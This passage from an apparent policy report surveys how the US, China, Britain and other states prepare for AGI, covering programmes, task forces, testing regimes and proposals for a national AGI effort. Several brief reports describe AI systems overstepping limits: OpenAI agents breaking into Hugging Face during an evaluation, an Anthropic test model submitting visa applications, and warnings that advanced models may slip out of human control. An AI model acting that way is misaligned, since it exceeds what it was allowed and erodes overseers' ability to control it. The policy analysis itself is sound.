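3. By 24 March (120 days), choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more.
4. By 22 July (240 days), review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments.
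5. By 21 August (270 days), try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge.

The Department of Energy published 26 challenges in February, well above the minimum. In July it chose its first projects, nearly 300 of them, from applications submitted from all 50 states, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). It added 18 more in October, bringing the first year's total to 297, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

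It is too early to judge the Genesis Mission's scientific results. In the summary of its first-year fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), the Department of Energy takes credit for mobilising researchers, securing "billions in public-private partnerships" and laying a foundation for later discoveries, all of which are inputs to research. Officials have also set the mission a more demanding goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Economists disagree about how to measure research productivity, so the target will be meaningless unless someone chooses a measure before 2035.

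### Money for Genesis

A president cannot appropriate money by executive order, so Genesis depends on what Congress gives the department. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that the October announcement included $159 million for "phase II" projects. That averages about $13 million for each of the twelve new projects, which can support a good research team for several years but is far too little to train a frontier model. American private investment in AI in 2024 was nearly 700 times the $159 million total. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because Genesis has made other awards and uses laboratories that taxpayers already fund.

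Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission. By November 2026 he had spent months asking Congress for more money, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, covers his vision of an "Internet of Science" and his denial that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Whether or not funds were diverted, a mission without a large appropriation of its own has to compete with the rest of the department's science for funding. A national AGI programme that began by executive order would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

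### Manhattan, Apollo and what Genesis is for

Officials have compared Genesis to both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Trump's order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". When the programme began, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called it the largest marshalling of federal scientific resources since Apollo, and Wright invoked both projects. The Manhattan comparison partly reflects the Department of Energy's own history, since several of its laboratories grew out of the bomb project.

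The comparisons are about effort and prestige more than design. Genesis is public and led by a civilian department, which makes it more like Apollo than Manhattan. But Apollo had one goal that anyone could check, while Genesis has 26 challenges and about 300 projects, so it looks more like a large research grant scheme attached to a shared computing system. That may well be right for science, where nobody knows in advance which projects will succeed.

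Genesis is also not a programme to build AGI, although its researchers use and train AI. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) gives the official aim as building "the world's most powerful scientific platform". AGI differs from other AI in its generality, which very little of this work needs. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, transformed part of biology but can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter. If Genesis produced twenty similar systems for fields such as fusion, materials and drugs, Wright could call the mission a triumph, but the country would be no closer to owning AGI.

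If a company announced AGI tomorrow, a programme to build AGI would lose much of its purpose, while Genesis would have a powerful new tool. Genesis already treats frontier developers as suppliers and partners. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

A later president could turn Genesis into the base of a national AGI programme, but that would take a new goal, far more money and probably a different kind of staff. In October 2025 the department and the chipmaker Nvidia announced Solstice, a planned supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It could train a large general model if the government chose to use it for that. Semiconductors are among the fields in the Genesis order, and better chips speed up all AI. Agents that can plan and run chemistry experiments might also help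 to run experiments on AI.

Genesis mainly helps government scientists and laboratories prepare for AGI. It teaches the scientists to work with advanced AI and gives the laboratories working relationships with the companies that make it. It does much less to prepare other agencies, such as tax authorities and unemployment offices.

### An AGI committee at the Pentagon

Congress put AGI into law in December 2025. Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy, required the Secretary of Defense to establish an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it together, and the other members are senior military officers and officials. Its duties include the following:

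- forecasting which technologies could lead to AGI, among them frontier models, AI agents and new kinds of chips
- assessing how rival countries are pursuing AGI and what they might do with it
- analysing how such systems would affect military operations and what they would require
- writing a policy for adopting and overseeing them, including ways for people to override them.

The committee has to report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and closes at the end of that year. It is unclear whether the committee has met.

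This is the closest the United States has come to planning for AGI by name. Statutory duties are harder to ignore than recommendations, and a future secretary cannot quietly drop them. But Congress asked only for analysis, from one department and for a limited time. It did not adopt the Manhattan-style programme that its advisory commission on China had recommended a year earlier.

The committee Congress created to study AGI is oddly short-lived. If AGI arrives in 2029, the committee will have been gone for more than a year, unless Congress extends it or the Pentagon makes its work permanent. The January report is therefore its main product. Much of the report's value will depend on whether other departments can read it, since a forecast of when AI could match skilled workers would be as useful to the Treasury as to the military.

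### The order on frontier models

*America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* mentions presidential action on "frontier security in 2026" without naming an order. The most likely candidate is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 after shelving an earlier draft in May. Its full title in the Federal Register includes "Innovation and Security".

Much of the order concerns cybersecurity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order gave a group of agencies, including the Treasury, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency, until 1 August to develop a voluntary framework for AI companies to disclose their models. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, had to open more routes into government for cybersecurity specialists by the same date. The Justice Department had to prioritise prosecuting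 crimes such as hacking and wire fraud committed with AI. Some of these tasks resemble parts of the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI, which Trump had rescinded.

The framework is the part that matters most for AGI, because it could let the government examine a dangerous model early. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, developers may give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days. Both versions ruled out any mandatory licence or advance approval.

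Thirty days is probably enough to run existing tests on a new model, but it is short for designing the new tests that testers are likely to need when a model does something unexpected. A developer can also decline to take part. Supporters of the order might answer that companies share more with a government that cannot veto their products, and that a licensing agency would fall behind the technology. They may be right about sharing, but a voluntary system works least well when a company has something to hide.

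The access also depends on a planned release, so it may come after the developer has already got the most important use out of a model. METR's findings on Anthropic concerned AI that was speeding up research inside the company. A developer that reached AGI might keep it in-house for months and use it to build the next model, and a framework for releases would not require it to tell anyone. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, not as part of a product launch.

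### "Super Intelligence": a name and an accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". The order applies only to new official documents and communications. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term, according to Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*.

The order used the existing legal definition of AI. It also gave Kratsios 60 days to draft a legal definition of SI, possibly with changes to the definition of AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. It is unclear whether he met the 28 November deadline. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use SI, but the announcement contained no new definition.

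Congress would have to enact the finished draft for it to become law, and Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 after winning November's midterm elections. The draft gives Kratsios an opportunity to propose a separate category for systems that match people across nearly all intellectual work. Lawmakers could then attach duties to that category, such as notifying the government. If he instead gives all AI the new name, the most obvious word for the most advanced systems will already have another legal meaning, and lawyers would have to invent a different term for actual superintelligence.

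AI executives signed a separate accord on the same day, after a White House summit (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The accord is voluntary and in effect leaves the companies to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", which implies that it is not legally enforceable. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

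The accord at least lets officials publicly hold companies to their commitments. Voluntary commitments are quick to agree on and have sometimes formed the basis of later rules. But companies tend to break them when keeping them would mean losing a lead over competitors, and the temptation to do so would be greatest with AGI.

### The "Super Intelligence Force"

Five days later Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter reported that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent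 are also members.

President Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal effort so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" while protecting Americans' interests (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). These goals can conflict, for instance when a safety test would delay an American model and let a Chinese one come out first, and Trump did not say which should take priority.

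The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. That started a 120-day window to work out how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The window closes around 12 February 2027. At the meeting, members agreed to commission the president's council of science advisers to write a report on AI risks. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The last topic is closest to the dangers people associate with AGI, since a government that loses control of a highly capable model may not be able to regain it.

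*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) notes that the members assigned work but did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a group on the companies' accord. Michael will build a system for AI developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The leaders also told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

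The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. This suggests that the Force is willing to look at what models do before release, which the June order's framework could easily miss. If Michael's system routinely covers such incidents, it will be one of the government's more useful preparations for AGI.

The Force has little power of its own. Presidents can ask officials to coordinate, but only Congress can give a task force new authority over companies, so the pressure has to come from agencies that already have that authority. Ferguson's commission can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. In November the Justice Department formed its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to act as its main link to the Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

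The guidance of 3 December came out of that work. Prosecutors will use it to judge a company's compliance programme, the internal system for preventing and catching lawbreaking. They weigh such programmes when deciding whether to charge a company and how harshly to treat it, so the guidance gives firms a reason to act before anything goes wrong. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the Department of Justice task force, wants companies to limit what their AI agents may do, monitor the effects as they happen and welcome independent testing. This is sensible for an ordinary bank as well as for a frontier developer. But the guidance relies on the threat of prosecution, which is poorly suited to harms that no law yet forbids or that nobody could undo.

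### What is still missing

The administration has not set a goal for AGI. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* promises that the country will win a "race for Super Intelligence", but the term also covers ordinary AI, so it is unclear what would count as winning. The website also predicts that whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem will set global standards. The Action Plan opened with almost the same sentence in 2025, with "AI" in place of "SI". That aim concerns market share and doesn't help officials decide whether the United States should try to reach AGI first, slow its development, or let companies get there and deal with the results.

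The government could set a modest goal for preparation, such as being able to test any frontier model before its developer uses it widely in-house, or having a costed plan for replacing income tax if wages fell sharply. The Genesis target of doubling research productivity shows that this administration will set ambitious goals when it knows what it wants.

Preparation has no budget line either. The Genesis awards fund science, and agencies must pay for the tasks in the June order and the work of the Force from their existing budgets unless Congress adds to them. Gil's months of lobbying suggest how hard that could be, even with a popular cause, a presidential order and projects across the country to show members of Congress. A labour economist seeking $20 million to model mass unemployment would have none of those advantages.

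Ownership is more complicated because it is divided. Wright is responsible for Genesis, the Pentagon's committee for military AGI, and Clayton for the Force. Clayton's group is the obvious candidate to take charge of the whole, because its members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary and it has direct access to the president. But its four leaders all run other large organisations, and nobody has said what happens to the group after February. If a company told the White House tomorrow that it had built AGI, Clayton would probably get the call, but it is less clear who would then direct the Labor Department.

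Some people in the administration would think this is a good thing. They would argue that companies should lead, that agencies should handle AI within their own fields, and that a single AGI office would either slow everything down or gather too much power. Those worries are reasonable for an office that could command companies, but much weaker for a small staff that keeps the plans, checks that departments have done their part and notices when two of them rely on the same assumption.

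The Pentagon committee's report is due on 31 January 2027, and the Force's allotted time ends about twelve days later. The committee answers to Congress and the Force to the president, so their findings will not be combined unless someone decides to do it.

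## What have China, Britain and other states done?

China's leaders publicly endorsed the development of general AI in April 2023, more than two years before Congress put AGI into American law. Most of their orders since then have been about spreading existing AI through the economy, although some state-backed institutes are trying to build AGI. Britain has concentrated on testing models, mostly from foreign companies, and its prime minister now wants an international agreement to keep AI under human control.

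### What Beijing has ordered

The State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan's targets, none of which required AGI, were for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time).

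China's leadership first mentioned general AI on 28 April 2023, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's two dozen most senior leaders, told officials to value its development, encourage innovation and guard against the risks. The public account of the meeting covered this in one sentence and gave no definition, budget or deadline. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI" such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five months earlier. An English translation that uses "AGI" may therefore present a remark about chatbots as a plan to build AI that matches the human mind.

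China's "AI Plus" policy, issued by the State Council in August 2025, calls for AI throughout science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and it puts the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, in charge of coordination. This is a policy of diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, so a factory that installs an AI inspection system counts towards it even if the system can do nothing else.

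The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues in this direction. In its recommendations for the plan, the party's Central Committee called for AI Plus to be carried out in full and for China to lead in industrial uses of AI. It reserved its most urgent language, "extraordinary measures", for a few core technologies, including chips. Better chips would remove one of the main obstacles to a Chinese AGI programme. But China also needs them for phones, cars and missiles, so its effort to make them is weak evidence that such a programme exists.

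Official statements in November 2026 focused more on safety. The planning agency said on 3 November that China would speed up AI legislation and write safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that the most advanced models were already showing signs of slipping out of human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, knew of no stronger language in such an authoritative Chinese publication. An essay in Qiushi does not bind any ministry, but it makes it easier for officials to raise the danger.

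### What the Beijing institutes are trying to build

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city government, and became known for very large models. Its Wu Dao 2.0, released in 2021, had 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. The two models used their parameters differently, so Wu Dao was not ten times as capable.

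Zhu Song-Chun left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). He doubts that training language models on ever more text will lead to AGI. He wants an agent that learns from little data, understands cause and effect, and has values that guide what it does. In 2024 the institute presented Tong Tong, a simulated child that looks after itself and its virtual home. BIGAI compared Tong Tong's abilities to those of a three- or four-year-old.

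In 2023, as a member of China's top political advisory body, Zhu also proposed a national programme for general AI with the status of "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era effort that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. His proposal would combine the Manhattan and Apollo models in one programme. The central government has not publicly adopted the idea. Beijing's city government went further than the central government that year, issuing measures to promote general AI that covered compute and data for large models as well as less conventional research.

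Chinese companies have more money to pursue AGI than the institutes are likely to get. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has made AGI the company's aim. In 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, later said it was working towards superintelligence. As in the United States, the largest publicly known efforts to build AGI are private, although the Communist Party has more ways to direct Chinese firms than the US government has to direct American ones.

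### Does China have a national AGI programme?

China's central government has published a goal and a coordinator for AI adoption, but neither for AGI, and it has announced no AGI budget.

Specialists disagree about how much this matters. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas et al., 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the city's efforts to put AI into its industries and streets as an alternative route to AGI. Systems that act in the physical world could learn things they would not learn from text. On this view, AI Plus might itself help to produce AGI, and anyone looking only for a Chinese copy of OpenAI would miss this. By contrast, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Selina Xu, a researcher on Chinese technology, argued in The New York Times in August 2025 that Silicon Valley had become preoccupied with AGI while China was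 concentrating on using the AI it already had.

The published orders fit Schmidt and Xu's reading better, since the orders' targets measure use and a ministry will usually work towards the target it has to report on. Hannas and colleagues are right that the state also pays for other routes to AGI, and BIGAI is good evidence of this, but funding several lines of research is much less than a crash programme. The largest uncertainty is secrecy. A Manhattan-style programme would not appear in a five-year plan, so its absence from one is weak evidence that none exists. Unexplained purchases of chips and power, or leading researchers who stop publishing, would be more informative.

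### Burnham's warning

On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, announced a change in policy to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the House of Commons' committees. He said that AI companies were approaching a point where they could develop AI with little or no human involvement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office calls this a "dangerous tipping point". The statement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This might lead from AGI to superintelligence, though the statement does not use the term AGI.

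Burnham proposed four principles:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts check how developers manage those risks.
4. Developers direct AI towards uses such as science and medicine and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

He suggested that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories, according to the transcript that committee chair Liam Byrne published (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). There they could see how a developer used a model before releasing it, which the voluntary American framework does not cover.

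The first principle is open to interpretation. A company could hand nearly all its research to AI and still say that its staff were able to step in. Whether that was true would depend on how fast the AI worked, how well they understood it and whether they were willing to let a competitor gain a few weeks. Burnham has not yet said what evidence of control a developer would have to produce.

### The Cabinet committee and the Manchester Compact

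Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which will pursue the benefits and manage the risks. As prime minister, he can settle disputes between departments, which is useful when the treasury, the business department and the security agencies want different things from the same company. How much the committee helps Britain prepare for AGI will depend on whether it gives departments specific tasks, such as planning for a sudden fall in income tax revenue.

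The proposed "Manchester Compact" would turn the four principles into an agreement among the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027. Burnham hopes leaders will sign it at their summit that November, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He accepts that AI is advancing so fast that governments may need to introduce safeguards before then, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

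Persuading the United States will be hard. In September, Burnham told the United Nations that Britain could be an "honest broker" on AI standards, hours after Trump said he would resist attempts to rein the technology in, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, home to most of the companies whose behaviour the compact is meant to change. But an agreement that suits every member may require very little, and a stricter one might lose the United States and China.

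### What the AI Security Institute contributes

Britain's main preparation for AGI is the AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests advanced models and studies how to make them safe. Rishi Sunak's government founded it in 2023. ABC News reported that the United States gives its equivalent about $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

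Britain's AI Security Institute gives ministers technical advice so that they do not have to rely on companies for it. In the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which Burnham read from at the hearing, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far the process would go. They also believed, again with high uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Existing safety methods had "significant limitations", and nobody had reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026).

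The letter shows how such an institute can change policy. Burnham said that the letter, along with conversations with the laboratories and other leaders, led him to speak. The institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

However, the institute cannot make a developer do anything. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, several of which would matter in an AGI crisis. The government has no statutory right of access to models, no adequate controls on what developers do with them internally and no power to halt a deployment. Developers do not have to report incidents. If the institute found that a new model could evade its operators' control, it could warn the company and the prime minister, but neither the institute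 nor the prime minister could order an unwilling company to stop. At the hearing, Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, which is the kind of information the institute would most need.

### The argument over a British AI bill

In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses of Parliament, called for legislation in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). It asked for bans on some uses of AI, advance approval for other uses that carry high risks, and a single regulator with power to punish wrongdoing. The fuller report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), is mainly about present harms, such as sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners. A regulator that could test models before release would still be useful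 if a model turned out to be AGI.

The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. Burnham wants international principles first, and has set no timetable for a bill. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), had told Byrne in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, argues that ministers in this period sought global leadership but failed to agree on how far their own rules should go.

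Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, has given a more practical reason not to require independent testing. He fears that Britain could lose access to foreign models if it alone required such tests, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). There is some precedent, since Meta withheld an advanced Llama model from the European Union in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. If AGI proved as useful as its developers hope, going without it for a year could harm Britain far more than going without one version of Llama harmed Europe.

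Reynolds's argument is weaker against less demanding laws. A duty to report serious incidents or protection for whistleblowers would probably not drive a company out of a large market. Britain also has more influence than most countries because Google DeepMind, though American-owned, has its headquarters in London. But no British law could stop a training run in California, so a bill and an international agreement would deal with different parts of the problem.

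### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments will never have an AI company like DeepMind to regulate, but they can already make most of their choices about access to AGI, cooperation with other countries and their own resilience.

The most immediate risk is losing access. A country whose hospitals and tax offices depend on one foreign model could be cut off by a price rise, an export ban or a dispute with the developer's government. To protect itself, it can negotiate contracts that guarantee notice before a service ends, use more than one supplier and keep enough computing power at home to run essential services. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer a fallback that a foreign supplier cannot switch off. The business committee warns that they are difficult to control after release, and many of the most popular ones are Chinese. A ministry would have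 to test them for hidden flaws, which requires some expertise.

A few countries have something to bargain with. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory those chips need. Britain can offer AI testing. Other countries may have cheap electricity or a large market, but developers can usually find those elsewhere.

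Pooling effort eases several of these problems. If twenty countries shared an institute with a budget like Britain's, each would pay about $4 million a year, which even a small finance ministry could afford. Each would need a few experts of its own to use the findings. Training a frontier model together would be far more ambitious. In 2025 the European Commission proposed to raise €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", shared sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. These could help Europe train large models, but member states would have to agree on where to put them and who could use them first.

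Countries can also pool their influence. In September 2026 Norway and Finland launched an initiative for international control of AI, and more than twenty countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to *Burnham*, a report in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad. Such a group partly answers Reynolds, because a developer might give up the British market to avoid a test but would lose much more if all these countries required the same one. Each country would have to refuse if a developer offered it early access in return for an exemption.

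Resilience is the measure that depends least on other governments. In November, a cyberattack took some services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said AI tools had enabled it. More AI-assisted attacks were reported to the National Cyber Security Centre that month than in the previous six months combined.

The British government has ordered a review of every department's cyber defences. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. But the bill does not yet cover government services such as the one the attackers hit, and ministers have promised only to review whether it should.

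Smaller countries could copy most of this, and add offline ways to pay pensions and run hospitals. But cyber defence will not help much if AGI lowers wages or moves profits abroad. A country that buys AI from a foreign company could collect less tax from its own workers while the company pays most of its tax elsewhere. Its finance ministry has as much reason to plan for AGI as the American Treasury does, and less chance of taxing the companies that profit from it.

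### Who names AGI, who prepares and who builds

| Government or institution | Names AGI? | Prepares for it? | Builds it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, in a 2025 defence law | In part | No national programme; companies are trying |
| China's central government | Ambiguously, in 2023 | In part, through safety standards and planned legislation | No announced programme; companies are trying |
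| BIGAI, in Beijing | Yes, in its own name | Not its main purpose | Trying, with state backing |
| Britain | Not in Burnham's statement, which warns of self-improving AI | Yes, mainly through testing and cyber defence | No national programme |

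## Who has proposed a national AGI programme, and what would it do?

The three best-known American proposals for a national AGI programme appeared within five months. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made its recommendation in November 2024, and the Special Competitive Studies Project sent its memo in January 2025. In April, *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argued for a programme modelled on Apollo instead. All three proposals are short. The commission's is one paragraph with two bullet points, so readers have to piece together much of the plan from what its members said later.

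### The commission's Manhattan Project

The first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. Congress created the commission in 2000 to monitor how economic ties with China affect national security. The commission's annual recommendations are not binding.

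The commission asked for two measures. One was to give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Most federal agencies get their money a year at a time, which makes them risky customers for a data centre that takes years to build and pay off. A multiyear contract commits the government for longer and usually requires it to compensate the supplier if it cancels, so the company can invest with more confidence.

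The other measure was a "DX rating" for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the higher of two ratings the government can give its orders under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. A supplier must normally accept a rated order and fill it before ordinary commercial orders, even if that delays them. DX orders also take priority over those with the lower rating, DO. In 2007 the Pentagon gave the DX rating to armoured vehicles that protected troops in Iraq from roadside bombs.

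Suppose a factory can make 100 large transformers a year and has sold them all to electricity companies. If the AGI programme places a DX order for 30, the factory has to deliver those first, and the electricity companies have to wait for 30 of theirs. A DX rating can therefore speed up one project at the expense of others, but it does not by itself increase supply. It would also be less useful if the Pentagon gave it to all AI projects, because rival developers could all hold DX orders for the same chips.

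*Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, a Hyperdimensional newsletter post from that week, notes that a DX rating does not let the government seize private property. But the rating would put the government first in line for every AI chip Nvidia sells, which the post describes as close to command-and-control power over whatever the programme needed.

The post also complains that the commission never justified the idea. The terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" apparently appear nowhere else in the report, which is nearly 800 pages long and covers AI competition with China in some detail. The commission did not explain who would lead the programme, whether the top AI companies would merge, whether their foreign employees could take part, or whether the military would release the finished system to the public. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Tong and Martina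 likewise found no specific investment strategies in the report.

These gaps would matter as soon as officials tried to write a contract, because they would need a test for whether a company had delivered AGI. Under the commission's strict definition, a company could build something extremely useful and still fail that test.

### What the commissioners said they meant

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios in early 2025 that the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He cited Apollo as well as the Manhattan Project because the government had relied on contracts with industry for both. So the commission's "Manhattan Project" need not mean a secret government laboratory, and its recommendation does not mention secrecy.

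Axios also asked whether people might lose control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged risks "along the way", but said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese one. That preference is reasonable, but it does not address whether anyone could control AGI. Schriver thought the administration would accept some regulation as the technology developed, but he worried more about American complacency while China surged ahead.

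Kuiken argued for urgency because China could surprise the United States at any time, and Washington should not count on its intelligence agencies for a warning. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's success that winter made this argument more persuasive. But if the agencies may not give warning, that is also a reason to spend more on monitoring Chinese AI, which would be much cheaper than building AGI.

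### What became of the recommendation

Congress has not created the programme, but in December 2025 it set up the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, which will study AGI.

The commission seems to have dropped the idea. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) has 28 items, and none of the public ones proposes an AGI programme. One item, on competition with China in advanced technology, is classified and could contain some version of it. The commission's top priority that year was a single agency for export controls and sanctions, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

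The commission's new technology goal was "Quantum First" by 2030, meaning a US lead in quantum computing for cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. It warned that first-mover advantage could have irreversible consequences. This proposal was more specific than the one for AGI because it included a date, three uses and a new institute for quantum software.

Schriver and Kuiken were chair and vice chair by the time the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on 18 November. Its AI chapter covers China's attempt to control the whole chain of AI production, from chip wafers to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes several of the 30 recommendations, but none of those it describes is for an AGI programme. One would require independent security reviews of Chinese open-weight models before Americans could use them for sensitive purposes. Another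 would make exporters of advanced AI chips to China prove that the sales did not take up manufacturing capacity the United States needed. Like the DX rating, the export rule is meant to keep scarce components for American use, but it puts the burden on sales to China instead of on other American customers.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing debate over whether to slow frontier AI down. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to slow down, and OpenAI suspended work on training its most advanced models. In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. A government that wanted to race to AGI through contracts would now have to persuade companies that had publicly promised to go more slowly.

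The idea could still return. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, Kuiken and another commissioner, Leland Miller, say their job is to raise issues that Congress is too busy to consider yet, and by that standard two years without a law is not long.

### Several moonshots at once

The Special Competitive Studies Project wanted several "moonshot" programmes to run in parallel to acquire AGI for national security. It argued that the country could afford more than one because AGI, unlike the space race, does not depend purely on hardware. The think tank's founder, Eric Schmidt, was less enthusiastic by August, when he and Selina Xu warned about Silicon Valley's preoccupation with AGI.

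Running several projects is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty. If three projects each had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 66%. But if all three used similar models, chips and training methods, they would tend to fail for the same reasons, and the benefit would be much smaller. Three projects could also be hard to afford, since Chessen and Martell thought training a single model could cost $100 billion by 2027. The memo does not estimate the total cost.

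The memo's most concrete project is a "Washington D.C. AGI System", a large computing cluster on a military base in the region. Building there would mean faster permits, help from military engineers and a system close to officials. A general would run the project under the president's AI adviser, an arrangement borrowed from Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 effort to develop Covid vaccines. Warp Speed also backed several candidates at once, so the comparison partly holds, but the memo proposes no test for AGI equivalent to the clinical trials that could show whether a vaccine worked.

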